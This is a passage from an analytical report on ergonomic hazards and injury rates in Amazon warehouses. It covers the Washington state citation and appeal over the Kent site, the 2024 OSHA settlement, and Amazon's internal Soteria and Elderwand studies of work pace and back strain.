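The committee that developed the equation chose its multipliers so that a lift within the limit would compress the lower spine with less than a set force, avoid exhausting the worker, and be acceptable to about three quarters of women. The frequency factor is based on studies of energy use and of the workloads people felt they could sustain, rather than on injury counts, so those studies don't show whether it predicts injury.

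Garg, Boda and colleagues (2014), in *The NIOSH Lifting Equation and Low-Back Pain, Part 1*, followed 258 workers at 30 workplaces for up to four and a half years, checking their backs every month and their jobs every quarter. Low back pain developed in 123 of them. The risk rose with the index of a worker's most demanding lift, reaching about four times that of workers with the lowest exposure. The risk also rose with the composite index, which combines all the different lifts in a job, but levelled off somewhat in the most demanding jobs.

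Lu, Waters and colleagues (2014), in *Efficacy of the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation to Predict Risk of Low-Back Pain*, followed 78 workers for a year, and about a third reported back pain. The odds were five to six and a half times as high for people in jobs with a composite index above 2 as for those in jobs at 1 or below. Because back pain was so common, those odds overstate the difference in risk. The researchers found no clear relation between the index and back pain when they treated the index as a continuous scale instead of sorting jobs into bands.

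Both studies are small, and both counted pain that people reported, which is more common and usually milder than a logged injury. They support treating an index above 2 as a warning, but offer much less support for fine distinctions, such as between the 0.56 and the 0.94 in the example. Neither separates the effect of pace from the effects of weight or reach, so they are weak support for using the index to set an exact speed, as the state's experts wanted to do.

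### Measuring hands and backs

Stowing, picking and packing involve light items and busy hands, so for these jobs the team used the hand activity limit. ACGIH, an American association of industrial hygienists, publishes it. An observer rates how busy the hand is from 0 to 10, and someone also rates or calculates the peak force on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most the person can exert. In the version in force since 2018, the highest acceptable force is

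5.6 − 0.56 × hand activity.

The limit on peak force falls from about 3.4 for a hand with an activity rating of 4 to 1.1 for a hand with a rating of 8. A related ACGIH limit, for arm fatigue, lowers the acceptable force as the muscles work a larger share of the time. Harrison and colleagues estimated force in two ways, by asking workers to rate their effort and by calculating it from the weight of the items.

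The inspection measured back strain more directly with the Lumbar Motion Monitor, a jointed frame worn along the spine that records how far and how fast the trunk bends and twists. A statistical model combines these movements with the lift rate and the turning force of the load to estimate the probability that the job resembles jobs with many recorded back injuries. Unlike the lifting equation, this method accounts for how each worker moves, so two workers handling the same box at the same shelf can get different results if one turns faster.

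### What the team found

Harrison and colleagues judged seven jobs hazardous for the lower back and three for the arms and hands.

| Job | Part of the body | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading trailers by hand | Lower back | Lifting index above 1 for loads over 5 lb; 79% of items weighed more |
| Unloading trailers with a machine | Lower back | 15.6 lifts a minute, too fast for the equation |
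| Stacking boxes on pallets | Lower back | 10.6 lifts a minute; acceptable rate was 3 for items up to 7.5 lb |
| Pulling pallets with a hand jack | Lower back | Average pull of 29.9 lb over 194 feet; acceptable once every two minutes |
| Stowing | Arms and hands | Average item well above both ACGIH limits |
| Picking | Arms and hands | Average item well above both ACGIH limits |
| Packing single items | Arms and hands | Average item well above both ACGIH limits |
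| Sorting items onto order shelves | Lower back | High risk on the motion monitor at every weight |
| Scanning outbound boxes | Lower back | 19 lifts a minute, too fast for the equation |
| Loading trailers | Lower back | 12 to 15 lifts a minute, unsafe for more than an hour |

The palletizing figures are detailed enough to separate the effect of pace from that of the other factors. According to Harrison and colleagues, workers could safely lift items of up to 2.5 pounds eight times a minute, or items of up to 7.5 pounds three times a minute. Dividing each weight by its frequency factor for a full day gives about 14 pounds in both cases, which is the limit the equation would recommend if pace didn't matter. The reach, height and twist of these lifts alone reduce the limit to little more than a quarter of the equation's 51-pound constant.

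Slowing down would therefore have made only some of the lifts acceptable. An 8.9-pound box, which three quarters of the loads exceeded, would have had an acceptable index of about 0.85 at one lift a minute. A 28.9-pound box, which a quarter of the loads exceeded, would have had an index above 2 even at one lift every five minutes. The warehouse needed equipment for those heavier boxes, and Harrison and colleagues recommended vacuum lifts and pallet stands that rise and rotate.

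The evidence is thinner for some of the other jobs. For pallet jacks, the guidelines the team used count a pull of more than 44 pounds as moderate risk, and the reported average was well below that. The finding seems to rest on how often people pulled, but the declaration gives no measured figure for this. For stowing, picking and packing, Harrison and colleagues state that the average item was "well above" the acceptable load but give neither number. They set that load low enough to suit three quarters of women. This is a normal choice for protecting a mixed workforce, but a job that fails the test may still be within the limits of many of the workers doing it.

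Workers loading trailers placed boxes as high as 82 inches, above the lifting equation's 70-inch limit. They also reached 25 inches out, the furthest the equation permits.

The survey fits these results, though only 51 workers answered it. Just over half rated their exertion from "somewhat hard" to maximal, and 61 percent felt at least moderately fatigued at the end of the day. Of the 18 who had been in pain during the previous week, 12 had taken medication for it and 10 had at least some difficulty keeping up with the pace.

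### A machine that improved postures and raised the pace

Amazon had already introduced a device to make unloading easier, which it calls the destuffer. It is a conveyor that extends into the trailer, with a platform that lifts the worker to the height of the boxes. It replaced a step stool and reduced bending and awkward reaches.

Goggins found that it also created two new problems. The platform was too small for people to turn with their feet, so they twisted at the waist instead. They also lifted much faster than on the stool, and their average rate of 15.6 lifts a minute was above the range the lifting equation covers.

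The motion monitor allows a rough comparison of unloading by hand and with the machine. When people unloaded by hand, the risk of a back disorder was at least moderate for boxes weighing 28.9 pounds or more, about a quarter of the total. When they used the machine, the risk became moderate at 13.9 pounds, and half of the boxes weighed more than that. The team did not randomly assign workers to the two methods, and the trailers may have held different goods. But the difference is consistent with what Goggins saw on the dock, and it is the clearest case at Kent of a machine reducing one strain while the work system added another.

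A posture score alone would probably not have revealed this problem, because it would have recorded less stooping and reaching and given little weight to speed. The simplest metric, lifts per minute, showed it. A warehouse could also compute that metric continuously from scans and conveyor sensors, without requiring anyone to wear a device.

The state wanted Amazon to make the destuffer safer rather than scrap it, and its list of possible fixes included conveyors with height-adjustable platforms. Goggins thought the machine would reduce injuries if it had a larger platform and people used it at a more reasonable pace. He thought it would be even better for goods to arrive on pallets so that nobody had to unload loose boxes.

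### Pace as a violation in its own right

The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Citation and Notice of Assessment* (2022) contains eleven ergonomic items, ten of which each concern one job, while the eleventh concerns the pace of work. The department alleged that Amazon expected workers to move very fast without enough time to recover, and that its systems for monitoring and disciplining them had a "direct connection" to musculoskeletal disorders. The department classed the violation as willful because it had already cited Amazon for similar hazards elsewhere in the state.

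Amazon replied that its expectations were achievable. It said it compared employees with their peers' actual performance and offered training and support only to those who fell below 95 percent of it. Harrison and colleagues objected that people differ too much in age, strength and stature for such a narrow margin to be safe. Such a target also has no fixed upper limit, because slower workers who speed up to reach 95 percent of the average raise both the average and the target.

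The experts' remedies would have built ergonomic metrics into the system that sets the work. For sorting items onto order shelves, they wanted a maximum lift rate that would keep the lifting index at or below 1.0. For picking and stowing, they proposed using the ACGIH limits to set the pace and programming the system to store heavy items about 30 inches above the floor in the robots' racks, with only light items at the top and bottom. The lift rate would strictly limit how fast the system could make people work, while the storage rule would change where it puts each item, with almost no loss of speed.

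While the appeal was pending, Goggins asked only for a written assurance that nobody at Kent would be disciplined for missing Amazon's rates. He wrote that the department had never told Amazon to recalculate the algorithms behind those rates. He was sceptical of the alternatives Amazon preferred. Rotating workers between jobs helps little when most of the jobs make similar demands, and he thought wearable devices that vibrate when someone bends awkwardly made workers feel at fault for a pace they did not choose.

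### The injury record at Kent

The case for the metrics would be stronger if the jobs with the worst scores also had the most injuries. Harrison and colleagues reproduce the site's yearly totals, from which we can calculate the following rates per 100 full-time workers.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-time | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
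| Light-duty | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| DART rate (both) | 14.1 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The rates were high compared with the 2020 DART rate of 4.0 for all American warehouses. It is less certain how far Kent stood out within Amazon, because the declaration gives the company's 2020 average as 6.3 in one sentence and as 9.0, for warehouses with 100 or more workers, in another.

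Amazon told the appeals board that ergonomic injury rates at Kent had fallen substantially over five years. Goggins replied that the rate of musculoskeletal disorders had gone up and down. The totals partly explain the disagreement. From 2017 to 2021, the lost-time rate fell by more than half, but the DART rate, which also counts restricted duty and job transfers, fell by only 28 percent. Light-duty cases jumped in 2019, when Amazon began its temporary light duty scheme.

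But these figures cover the whole building, so they show that people at Kent got hurt unusually often, though not whether palletizers got hurt more often than people in the two jobs the inspectors cleared. Testing that would take the number of injuries and hours worked in each job, and with only two cleared jobs for comparison, the result could easily have been inconclusive.

### The appeal

In Washington, an employer that appeals a citation must normally start fixing the hazard while it appeals, unless the Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals grants a delay. Amazon requested a delay, arguing that the state wanted "a fundamental redesign and retrofit" of a 1.1 million square foot building before proving anything. In the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Department's Opposition to Motion to Stay Abatement* (2022), the state's lawyers pointed out that Amazon's filings did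 not criticise how the inspectors had collected or analysed their data. The board refused the delay in May 2022 because Amazon had failed to notify its workers of the citation. Amazon then sued in federal court, where a judge dismissed the case in March 2023, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Loses Washington State Warehouse Worker Safety Suit* (2023).

The trial before the board began in July 2023 and covered four citations, which the Attorney General of Washington (2023) listed by number in a letter to the judge. Only the last, 317965723, concerned the Kent warehouse. Two of the others were for a warehouse in DuPont and one was for a warehouse in Sumner.

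By then Amazon was challenging the measurements. The Chronicle reported that its lawyer argued in his opening statement that the state's techniques did not account for the variety of work at Amazon and that the inspectors had used them incorrectly. The state's lawyer accused Amazon of trying to escape the law by claiming that the tools did not suit "the new modern type of workplace we have invented". Amazon's first objection has some merit. The basic lifting equation describes one repeated lift, while an unloader handles boxes of many weights at many heights. The manual handles this with a composite index, but the declaration contains average rates and weight thresholds, not composite scores. The objection is much weaker where the rate alone was too high, since no mixture of boxes makes 19 sustained lifts a minute acceptable under the equation.

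The judge, Stephen Pfeifer, vacated all four citations in July 2024. The Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) gives two of his reasons. He found that Amazon had a robust health and safety programme, and that the state had been "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs. The state asked the full board to review the decision, arguing that it had never prosecuted a case with "even a remotely similar level of injuries". In October the board declined without explaining why.

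A good programme bears on whether an employer has met its legal duty, but it doesn't change how many boxes a person lifts in a minute. The other reason is central to using ergonomic metrics as an audit. The state had scores for jobs and injury rates for buildings, and it relied on published research to connect them. Ergonomists ordinarily do this, because the tools are meant to find dangerous jobs without waiting for enough people to get hurt in each one. The judge evidently wanted evidence of the connection at Amazon itself. If other courts take the same view, a metric validated elsewhere will not be enough, and regulators will need injury records by job, which employers mostly hold.

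The department disagreed with the judge on both the facts and the law and said it would appeal to a superior court, which can decide the case again on the record of the 2023 trial. It could still appeal in December 2024. Unless a court has since reversed the board, the dismissal stands and Amazon does not owe the $60,000.

### The federal settlement

Federal inspectors had meanwhile built a similar case in other states. Beginning in the summer of 2022, OSHA inspected ten Amazon facilities and cited them for ergonomic hazards. Trials were due to start in January 2025, but the two sides settled in December 2024. Under the US Department of Labor's *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement*, Amazon admitted nothing and the government withdrew all but one of the citations.

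The surviving citation concerns a warehouse in Waukegan, Illinois, where the government alleged that Amazon had not sufficiently implemented its own policies for moving heavy televisions, such as lifting in teams or using pallet jacks. It has little to do with the pace of work. The government raised the fine for this violation from $15,625 to $145,000. The increase let the US Department of Labor announce that Amazon would pay more than 90 percent of what OSHA had originally assessed in the ergonomics citations.

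The agreement requires Amazon to keep a corporate team that includes certified ergonomists, assign a trained person to each site, assess the ergonomic risks there every year and introduce feasible controls. Amazon must also meet OSHA twice a year to discuss injury trends and the results of trials. These obligations don't include a maximum lift rate or a maximum lifting index for any job. The corporate team does its basic assessments by type of warehouse, so they could miss a site where people work faster than at others of the same design. The annual site assessment might catch this if the assessor measures the pace of work.

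Douglas Parker, the Labor Department's head of workplace safety, said the settlement would improve conditions for several hundred thousand workers and that "the ball is in the company's court". Amazon said the agreement acknowledged its progress and noted that the company should keep following its existing policies, according to Good Morning America's *OSHA reaches largest-of-its-kind settlement with Amazon over hazardous working conditions*. The wording favours Amazon's account, since most of the obligations require it to "continue" something. But OSHA gained the right to inspect the ten cited facilities for compliance without a warrant, and it can ask a court to enforce the terms.

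OSHA also gave up some of its freedom to inspect. When a worker at a covered warehouse complains about an ergonomic hazard, the agency must in most cases first email Amazon, which then has two weeks to describe its assessments and controls. If the answer satisfies OSHA, it will not inspect or issue a citation. In those cases, an audit like the one at Kent, in which outsiders measured the work, would happen only if Amazon failed to satisfy the agency.

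Some of the controls Amazon listed in the agreement resemble the experts' proposals for Kent, such as its algorithms for keeping picking and stowing between mid-thigh and shoulder height. For a warehouse in New York State, Amazon also listed the "Destuff-It", a portable conveyor for unloading trailers, as a measure that reduces ergonomic risk. The entry includes training for its users but no limit on how fast they may lift.

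The settlement doesn't cover Kent, because Washington enforces its own safety law. The federal government promised only to encourage such states to resolve their cases similarly. The agreement lasts two years from the day both sides had signed it. The Labor Department signed on December 18, 2024, so in early December 2026 the agreement had about two weeks left, unless one side had withdrawn after the first year or both had agreed to a third year. Once it ends, Amazon no longer has to give OSHA the annual assessments, and OSHA can send an inspector without emailing first.

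## Amazon's internal studies of work speed and injury

Amazon has the records that Washington's inspectors lacked, which show each worker's job, speed, and reported injuries. From 2020 to 2022, teams inside the company used such data to study whether faster work hurts people. One project, Soteria, concluded that it does, then calculated how fast pickers could work without raising the injury rate. Another, Elderwand, proposed a maximum number of picks per shift and software to enforce it. Amazon says it never used Soteria's analysis and that Elderwand's software did not work.

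Both projects became widely known through the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), which the majority staff wrote under Senator Bernie Sanders, then chairman of the committee on health, education, labor and pensions. It is a critic's account, from an investigation that Sanders opened by telling Amazon's chief executive that the company's warehouses were "uniquely dangerous". Amazon gave his staff 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff, and only eight internal papers on speed and injury. The staff had learned of those papers from testimony in the Washington case, so the selection reflects what mattered to the lawyers there, and it includes no emails or other internal messages. The Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C* reproduces the papers, and in several places they are weaker evidence, or more favorable to Amazon, than the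 staff's summary suggests.

### The fall in injuries in 2020

Amazon's injury rates fell when COVID-19 reached the United States. In its North American fulfilment centres, the rate for all reported injuries, including those that needed only first aid, fell from 30.4 per 100 full-time workers in the first 11 weeks of 2020 to 21.5 over the next 29, while the recordable rate fell from 7.2 to 5.4. In May the company set up Project Soteria to find the cause of the decline. The team, which included two Ohio State University professors specialising in musculoskeletal disorders, analysed 42 variables for 422,895 workers over 28 weeks.

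Its first model ranked eight policy changes by their estimated effect on a worker's chance of reporting an injury. Unlimited unpaid time off ranked first, followed by sending medical staff to workstations instead of using first-aid rooms, and then pausing write-ups for slow or careless work. A temporary pay rise had almost no estimated effect. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the other variables most strongly correlated with injuries were the number of orders at a site, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight that worker lifted.

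The team also asked whether Amazon should shorten shifts to eight hours to reduce injuries from fatigue. It found that only 16.5 percent of injuries with a recorded time happened in the last two and a half hours of a shift, fewer than if injuries were spread evenly. This is some evidence that accidents don't surge as workers tire. It is weaker evidence about injuries from strain that builds up over hours or weeks, because these have no exact time and workers may report them the next morning.

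### Write-ups and time off

Amazon's software compares workers who do the same job in the same building each week and flags the slowest 5 percent. In a September 2024 letter published by the Senate HELP Committee, Amazon's lawyers stressed that a manager first looks for an innocent explanation, such as broken equipment, and that dismissals are rare, at 0.06 percent of entry-level fulfilment centre staff a week. That is about 3 percent a year, which may be enough for most workers to know someone who lost a job this way.

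Soteria found that workers in robotic warehouses had a 0.51 percent chance of injury if they had no write-ups, 1.02 percent after a first warning for slow work and 1.2 percent after a second or final one. The team blamed the higher risk on stress and fear of dismissal, noting that it was similar, at 1.1 percent, after a warning for poor quality, which ought to make people slow down.

The quality warnings suggest that speed alone can't explain the pattern. But they also fit a simpler explanation, in which a worker with a sore shoulder slows down or makes mistakes, gets a warning, and reports the injury afterwards. New workers may also get more warnings and injuries while they learn the job. The percentages are raw comparisons that don't adjust for either possibility.

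The finding on time off has a similar problem. The Soteria team calculated that 15 more hours of available leave cut a full-time worker's chance of reporting an injury by 15 percent. That figure combines unpaid time off, paid time off and vacation, but the regression in the October 2020 paper has a separate coefficient for each. Fifteen more hours of vacation are associated with about 30 percent lower odds of injury, and the same amount of paid time off with about 15 percent lower odds. For unpaid time off, which was the subject of the team's main recommendation, the odds are just over 1 percent lower.

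It is also uncertain whether having little leave left leads to injuries or injuries lead workers to use up their leave. The regression uses the leave a worker has left, and many workers in the University of Illinois Chicago survey had used leave because they were in pain. The October paper forecast that cutting unpaid leave from 40 to 26 hours a quarter would raise injury reports by 25 percent. It does not show the calculation, and the regression implies a rise of about 1 percent.

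The team first recommended that Amazon continue the pause in speed-related write-ups and test more generous time off. Leaders refused and, according to the August 2020 paper, wanted proposals to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". The team then suggested flagging the slowest 3 percent instead of 5. Amazon did so when it resumed write-ups that October, but later went back to 5. The Senate HELP Committee overstates the case when it concludes that it has no evidence Amazon adopted any of Soteria's recommendations, since its own report describes the temporary 3 percent threshold. According to the August paper, leaders had also approved a plan for workers to earn unpaid time off gradually, starting in 2021, but it is unclear whether Amazon carried this out.

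### What the pandemic months can show about cause

Soteria's team called its models causal. Estimating a policy's effect from records like these requires comparing workers who had the policy with similar workers who did not. Few such comparisons were possible in spring 2020, because Amazon changed many things almost everywhere within eight weeks.

| Change | Start in 2020 | End |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited unpaid time off | March 6 | April 30 |
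| Higher pay | March 15 | May 30 |
| Pause in write-ups for slow work | March 18 | October |
| Online orientation for new staff | March 23 | Still in force in October |
| Social distancing | April 1 | Still in force in October |
| First aid at the workstation | April 14 | Still in force in October |
| Flexible voluntary time off | May 1 | Still in force in October |

Amazon also announced 175,000 hires that spring and stopped monitoring work rates in early March. Shelves were less full, which makes picking and stowing easier. Some workers may have avoided medical staff for fear of infection. A statistical model can adjust for differences in age, workload or local case numbers, but it can do little to separate the effects of two policies that begin in the same fortnight at every site. The same problem arises when the paper connects a rise in injuries in early May with an increase in write-ups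 for attendance and behaviour, because unlimited unpaid leave had ended only days before.

Comparisons between sites give limited evidence that the pause reduced injuries. Injuries fell less at warehouses for large goods, which had given fewer write-ups for speed and quality before the pandemic. But the October 2020 paper mentions similar falls in other parts of Amazon's business and in Europe, which could point to a company-wide cause.

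Part of the fall may have come from workers reporting fewer of their injuries. The team suspected that workers mentioned fewer aches once they could no longer walk to a first-aid room, and the October paper often refers to "injury reporting" where the August one had "injury". But recordable injuries fell by 25 percent, close to the 29 percent fall in all injuries, and they should have fallen much less if workers had merely stopped reporting minor complaints. Injuries therefore probably did become less common when Amazon relaxed the pressure on its workers, but the data can't show how much slower work, more rest, less fear of dismissal or emptier shelves each contributed.

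### An injury limit inside a productivity problem

After leaders turned down its first proposals, the Soteria team treated speed and safety as a single optimization problem for robotic warehouses. In simplified form, the August 2020 paper sets it out as

maximize rate × hours × headcount, subject to injury(x) ≤ t,

where x stands for eight conditions at a site, injury(x) is the injury likelihood that a model predicts from them, and t is the highest likelihood the company will accept. The rate must also stay close to what a second model predicts for the same conditions, so the program can't simply assume that people will work faster. Each condition has a minimum and a maximum. Solving the problem for many values of t produces a curve with the highest pick rate for each level of injury.

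This is a hard limit on harm, but how much it protects workers depends on where the company sets t. In the paper's main example, t is the existing injury likelihood of 0.5 percent, and pickers could go from about 282 items an hour to 341 if other conditions also changed.

| Condition | At the time | Optimized |
|---|---|---|
| Items picked per hour | 283 | 341 |
| Unused unpaid leave per quarter | 7.4 hours | 52.7 hours |
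| Voluntary time off per week | 0.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Workers with write-ups | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Headcount, as a share of the maximum | 79% | 100% |
| Fullness of the storage bins | 82% | 80% |
| Hours worked per day | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Social-distancing score | 90% | 92% |

With the limit at the current level, any measure that makes work safer leads to faster work. More leave, for example, lowers the predicted risk, and the program then raises the rate until the risk is back at the limit. A site's output, calculated as rate times hours times headcount, would grow by about 54 percent. If the likelihood of injury is per worker, the number of people hurt would grow by 26 percent, in line with headcount, while injuries per item picked would fall by 18 percent. The company could therefore describe the same plan as safer based on injuries per item, equally safe based on risk per worker, or more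 dangerous based on the number of people hurt.

The eightfold increase in write-ups is hard to reconcile with the team's finding that write-ups are associated with twice the injury risk. The program may have recommended them because they raised the predicted pick rate, while extra leave offset the added injuries. The data may also have been too coarse. The first model used records for individual workers, but the optimization used daily averages for each site from January to June 2020, and few sites can have combined so many write-ups with so much leave.

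The result for packers shows how wrong such a model can be. According to the model, they could work 2.3 times as fast with no more injuries. The team admitted that this was not feasible for all packing jobs, since its data treated all packers as doing the same work. The reported size of the risk is also doubtful. The paper's graph gives 0.5 percent as a daily likelihood, which over 200 ten-hour shifts would mean about one injury per worker per year. That is at least three times the total injury rate in the same set of papers, so the figure probably covers a week.

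Amazon also did not fully control two of the eight conditions. How full the bins are depends on what sellers send in, and workers who are given more leave may not keep a larger balance. Since the model counted reported injuries, a site could have stayed within the limit by discouraging reports. The Senate HELP Committee found no sign that Amazon used the optimized rates.

### Job rotation and slower robots

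In a later Soteria pilot, between April and June 2021, a warehouse in Washington State moved pickers to a different job for at least a quarter of their shift. Musculoskeletal disorders fell by half, according to initial results cited by the Senate HELP Committee. Average speed dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end it was higher than before the pilot. The result is encouraging because it suggests that the conflict between output and injury can be temporary. But a single warehouse may see only a few such injuries in three months, and the committee gives no case numbers. Amazon says publicly that it uses job rotation, but doesn't connect it to this pilot.

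In 2022 the team proposed a pilot to slow the robots. A new shelf would arrive 10 to 15 seconds after the last one left, giving the picker's arms some of the rest that walking once provided. Amazon's head of workplace safety had by then asked Core AI, another internal team of economists, engineers and scientists, to audit Soteria's work. Core AI advised against the pilot, and Amazon dropped it.

Core AI analysed data from May 2020 to March 2022 and found "no strong evidence that higher UPH [units per hour] is associated with higher ...". Faster workers had fewer recordable injuries, and those who averaged 250 units an hour were hurt almost half as often as those who averaged 100. The team attributed this to differences in workers' "frailty", its term for a person's inherent likelihood of injury, and said that frailer people also tend to work more slowly.

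Amazon's lawyers argued that Soteria had missed this because it used averages for whole sites and failed to account for other causes of injury. They cited Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation across groups disappears or reverses within them. The judge in the Washington case accepted Core AI's analysis. The lawyers' criticism applies to Soteria's optimization, but not obviously to its first model, which used data on individual workers, according to the October 2020 paper. Amazon did not release the 2022 analysis that led to the proposal for slower robots, so outsiders can't judge whether it had this flaw.

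Individual data can also mislead. In the invented example below, two warehouses employ the same mix of people, but one runs its robots faster.

| | Slower robots | Faster robots |
|---|---|---|
| Frailer pickers | 200 items an hour, 10 injuries per 100 | 250 items an hour, 12 injuries per 100 |
| Sturdier pickers | 250 items an hour, 4 injuries per 100 | 300 items an hour, 5 injuries per 100 |

Both kinds of picker get hurt more often where the robots are faster. But an analyst who pools the workers and sorts them by speed finds 10 injuries per 100 at 200 items an hour, 8 at 250 and 5 at 300, which makes speed look protective. Comparing fast workers with slow ones helps to show who gets hurt. Whether to slow the robots depends on what happens to the same people at a different pace, and Core AI could not follow individuals over time.

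Core AI's report acknowledged this, and also that some people may have worked slowly because they were already injured. Core AI had no data on the rates that managers expected, so it could not rule out that high targets make people rush and get hurt. Its finding therefore falls well short of showing that pace is harmless, though these gaps do not prove Soteria right. The Senate HELP Committee objects that ergonomics is supposed to fit the job to the worker. That is a fair criticism of blaming frail people, but it does not address whether they get hurt more.

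A third team, in business intelligence, compared monthly injury rates with three measures of productivity from January 2017 to April 2022. In robotic warehouses for small and medium-sized goods, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.76. In three other types of building, they were weak or absent. Austin Nichols, a Core AI economist, objected that the analysis ignored factors such as how long people had worked there. Tenure matters because busy months bring in many new workers. But this happens in other buildings too, so it would not easily explain why the correlation was so much stronger where robots set the pace.

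Amazon argues more broadly in its public reply that its deliveries became faster from 2019 to 2023 while its recordable injury rate in the United States fell by 28 percent, which it considers the opposite of what the committee's title implies. The company attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers. If that is the reason, delivery speed does not indicate how many items a picker handles in an hour, and the argument does not resolve the dispute between Soteria and Core AI.

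### Adding up the load on the lower back

Elderwand examined strain on the body instead of injury records. Amazon's ergonomists wanted to know how many picks a person could make in a ten-hour shift at a robotic station before the total load on the lower back became too high. They used cumulative low-back compression, which adds up the force squeezing the lower spine over the shift.

A computer model of the human body first estimates the peak compression in each part of the job. The ergonomists then combine each force with how often it occurs and how long it lasts. The result is force multiplied by time, and a shift's total is measured in millions of newton-seconds, or meganewton-seconds (MN·s). The Elderwand paper proposes a limit of 22.5 MN·s. Spread over nine hours of actual work, that equals a constant force of about 690 newtons, roughly the weight of a 70-kilogram person.

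The ergonomists considered the lifting equation's 15-minute averages too short for work at Amazon. Their measure counts everything in the shift, so grouping the same lifts differently doesn't lower it. But it covers only the back, and a picker's wrists and shoulders may reach their limits before the back does.

The model reached 22.5 MN·s at between 1,690 and 1,940 picks, depending on posture and how people used the station's ladder. The team chose the most permissive figure, 1,940, as its limit. Pickers in Amazon's robotic warehouses had averaged 2,398 picks in August 2021, and site leaders said some exceeded 3,000. Three workers told the Senate HELP Committee that managers expected 350 picks an hour, above the 216 an hour the limit allows. Amazon denies that it has required rates.

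The paper estimates that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 percent, and the committee repeats this figure, but the arithmetic does not support it.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in picks | (2,398 − 1,940) ÷ 2,398 | 19.1% |
| Average above the chosen limit | (2,398 − 1,940) ÷ 1,940 | 23.6% |
| Average above the stricter limit | (2,398 − 1,690) ÷ 1,690 | 41.9% |
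| Reduction implied by the paper's slope | 4.58 × 0.7% to 0.9% | 3% to 4% |

The 19.1 percent is the reduction in picks. It would equal the reduction in risk only if risk were proportional to the number of picks. According to the same paper, each additional 100 picks raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 percent. The limit would remove 458 picks, so on that basis the risk would fall by only 3 to 4 percent.

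The slope measures compression, not injury risk. Another 100 picks add 0.16 to 0.20 MN·s, or 0.7 to 0.9 percent of the 22.5 MN·s limit. If the line stays straight down to zero picks, about 19 MN·s would remain, presumably from standing and moving about. Whether the true benefit is closer to 3 percent or 19 percent depends on what damages the back. The limit would help very little if the cause is total compression over the day, but the benefit could be close to the percentage cut in picks if the cause is mainly repeated bending and reaching. The paper describes injury as damage that accumulates from repeated loads, which favours the larger figure, but it contains no injury data to test this.

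The Senate HELP Committee introduces an error when it says that pickers exceeded the recommended compression by up to 41 percent. That percentage refers to the number of picks. The paper's slope implies that the average picker's compression was only about 3 to 6 percent over the limit.

### Software that would have enforced breaks

Amazon already had a program called Mind & Body Moments, which interrupts work once an hour for 30 seconds of stretching or breathing exercises. It reached 719,000 users in 2021, but the Elderwand paper reports that it had not reduced recordable musculoskeletal disorders. The team planned to turn the program into a limit on repetition.

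The new version would compare each picker's speed with the target of 216 items an hour. After 30 minutes, anyone above the target would be offered an optional break. After 45 minutes, a message would advise the worker to slow down. After an hour, the screen would stop assigning work until the worker's average fell back to the target. Anyone on course for more than about 3,000 picks a shift would get a compulsory break every 15 minutes, so that nobody could earn one long rest by rushing.

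A picker working at the average speed of 266 items an hour would need about 14 minutes of rest after each full hour of picking, or about an hour and three quarters over a shift. To fill the same orders, a warehouse would need at least 24 percent more picker shifts. This increase helps explain why the team worried about a "huge operational impact", and it shows how far normal work was from the company's own proposed limit.

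The software limited the number of picks but not the speed between breaks. Someone who picked very fast for 15 minutes and then rested could stay within the limit while rushing each movement more than before. The paper treats pace as a separate risk, more social and individual than physical.

### The trial that Amazon did not run

The team designed a randomized experiment that could have resolved much of the dispute between Soteria and Core AI. They would have imposed the limit for four months at 25 of the 60 robotic warehouses in the United States with the worst injury records for picking, and left the other 35 unchanged. Random assignment would have made it unlikely that frailty, local management or seasonal demand differed systematically between the groups. The team also planned to test what workers knew about posture and stretching, to separate the effect of fewer picks from the effect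 of the program's health advice.

Even this trial might have been too small. The team based its calculations on a 20 or 25 percent reduction in injuries. It estimated that 20 sites over five months would have only a 60 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction. If the true effect was 3 or 4 percent, a trial at 25 sites would almost certainly have missed it, and Amazon might have concluded that repetition did not affect injuries.

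Before the experiment, the team planned a "pre-pilot" at a single warehouse in August 2022. They would judge it by whether it disrupted operations or harmed workers' or customers' experience, because one site was too small to show an effect on injuries. The Senate HELP Committee presents these criteria as proof that Amazon put productivity first, but checking for practical problems is a normal step before a large trial, and the plan for the trial itself made injuries the main measure of success.

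Amazon's descriptions of the outcome differ. In September 2024, its lawyers wrote that Elderwand found no evidence that the breaks affected musculoskeletal disorders. Amazon likewise says that the pilot examined how the breaks affected pace and these disorders, and that "the intervention was ineffective". In October 2024, however, the lawyers said that the pre-pilot had tested whether the software could keep workers under the limit, and that it could not. An Amazon witness had testified that the program could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled people's work.

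The October explanation is the most plausible because it matches what a trial at one site could establish. By that account, the tool failed and the effect of fewer repetitions was never tested. Amazon could have tried other ways to apply the limit, such as releasing shelves more slowly or lowering the rates managers expected. It has released no results from the pre-pilot, so it is unclear how far workers exceeded the limit or what happened to operations.

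The company's lawyers also warned, reasonably, against treating 1,940 as a general safety limit, since it depends on assumptions about shelf heights, item weights and body size at one type of station. They said Amazon had chosen to change the height of the work instead, with software called ErgoPick. The US National Safety Council reports that ErgoPick reduced picks from low bins by 11 percent and from high bins by 2.3 percent, and improved peak forces by an average of 0.5 percent.

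Amazon says its software for picking and stowing at better heights has reduced the cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5 percent and on the shoulder by 7 percent. If the company calculated the back figure as Elderwand did, the software relieved the back slightly more than the repetition limit would have, and without the extra staff. But it doesn't give the arms more rest, and managers can still cancel out the benefit by raising the number of picks.

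## Robots that minimize a co-worker's posture score

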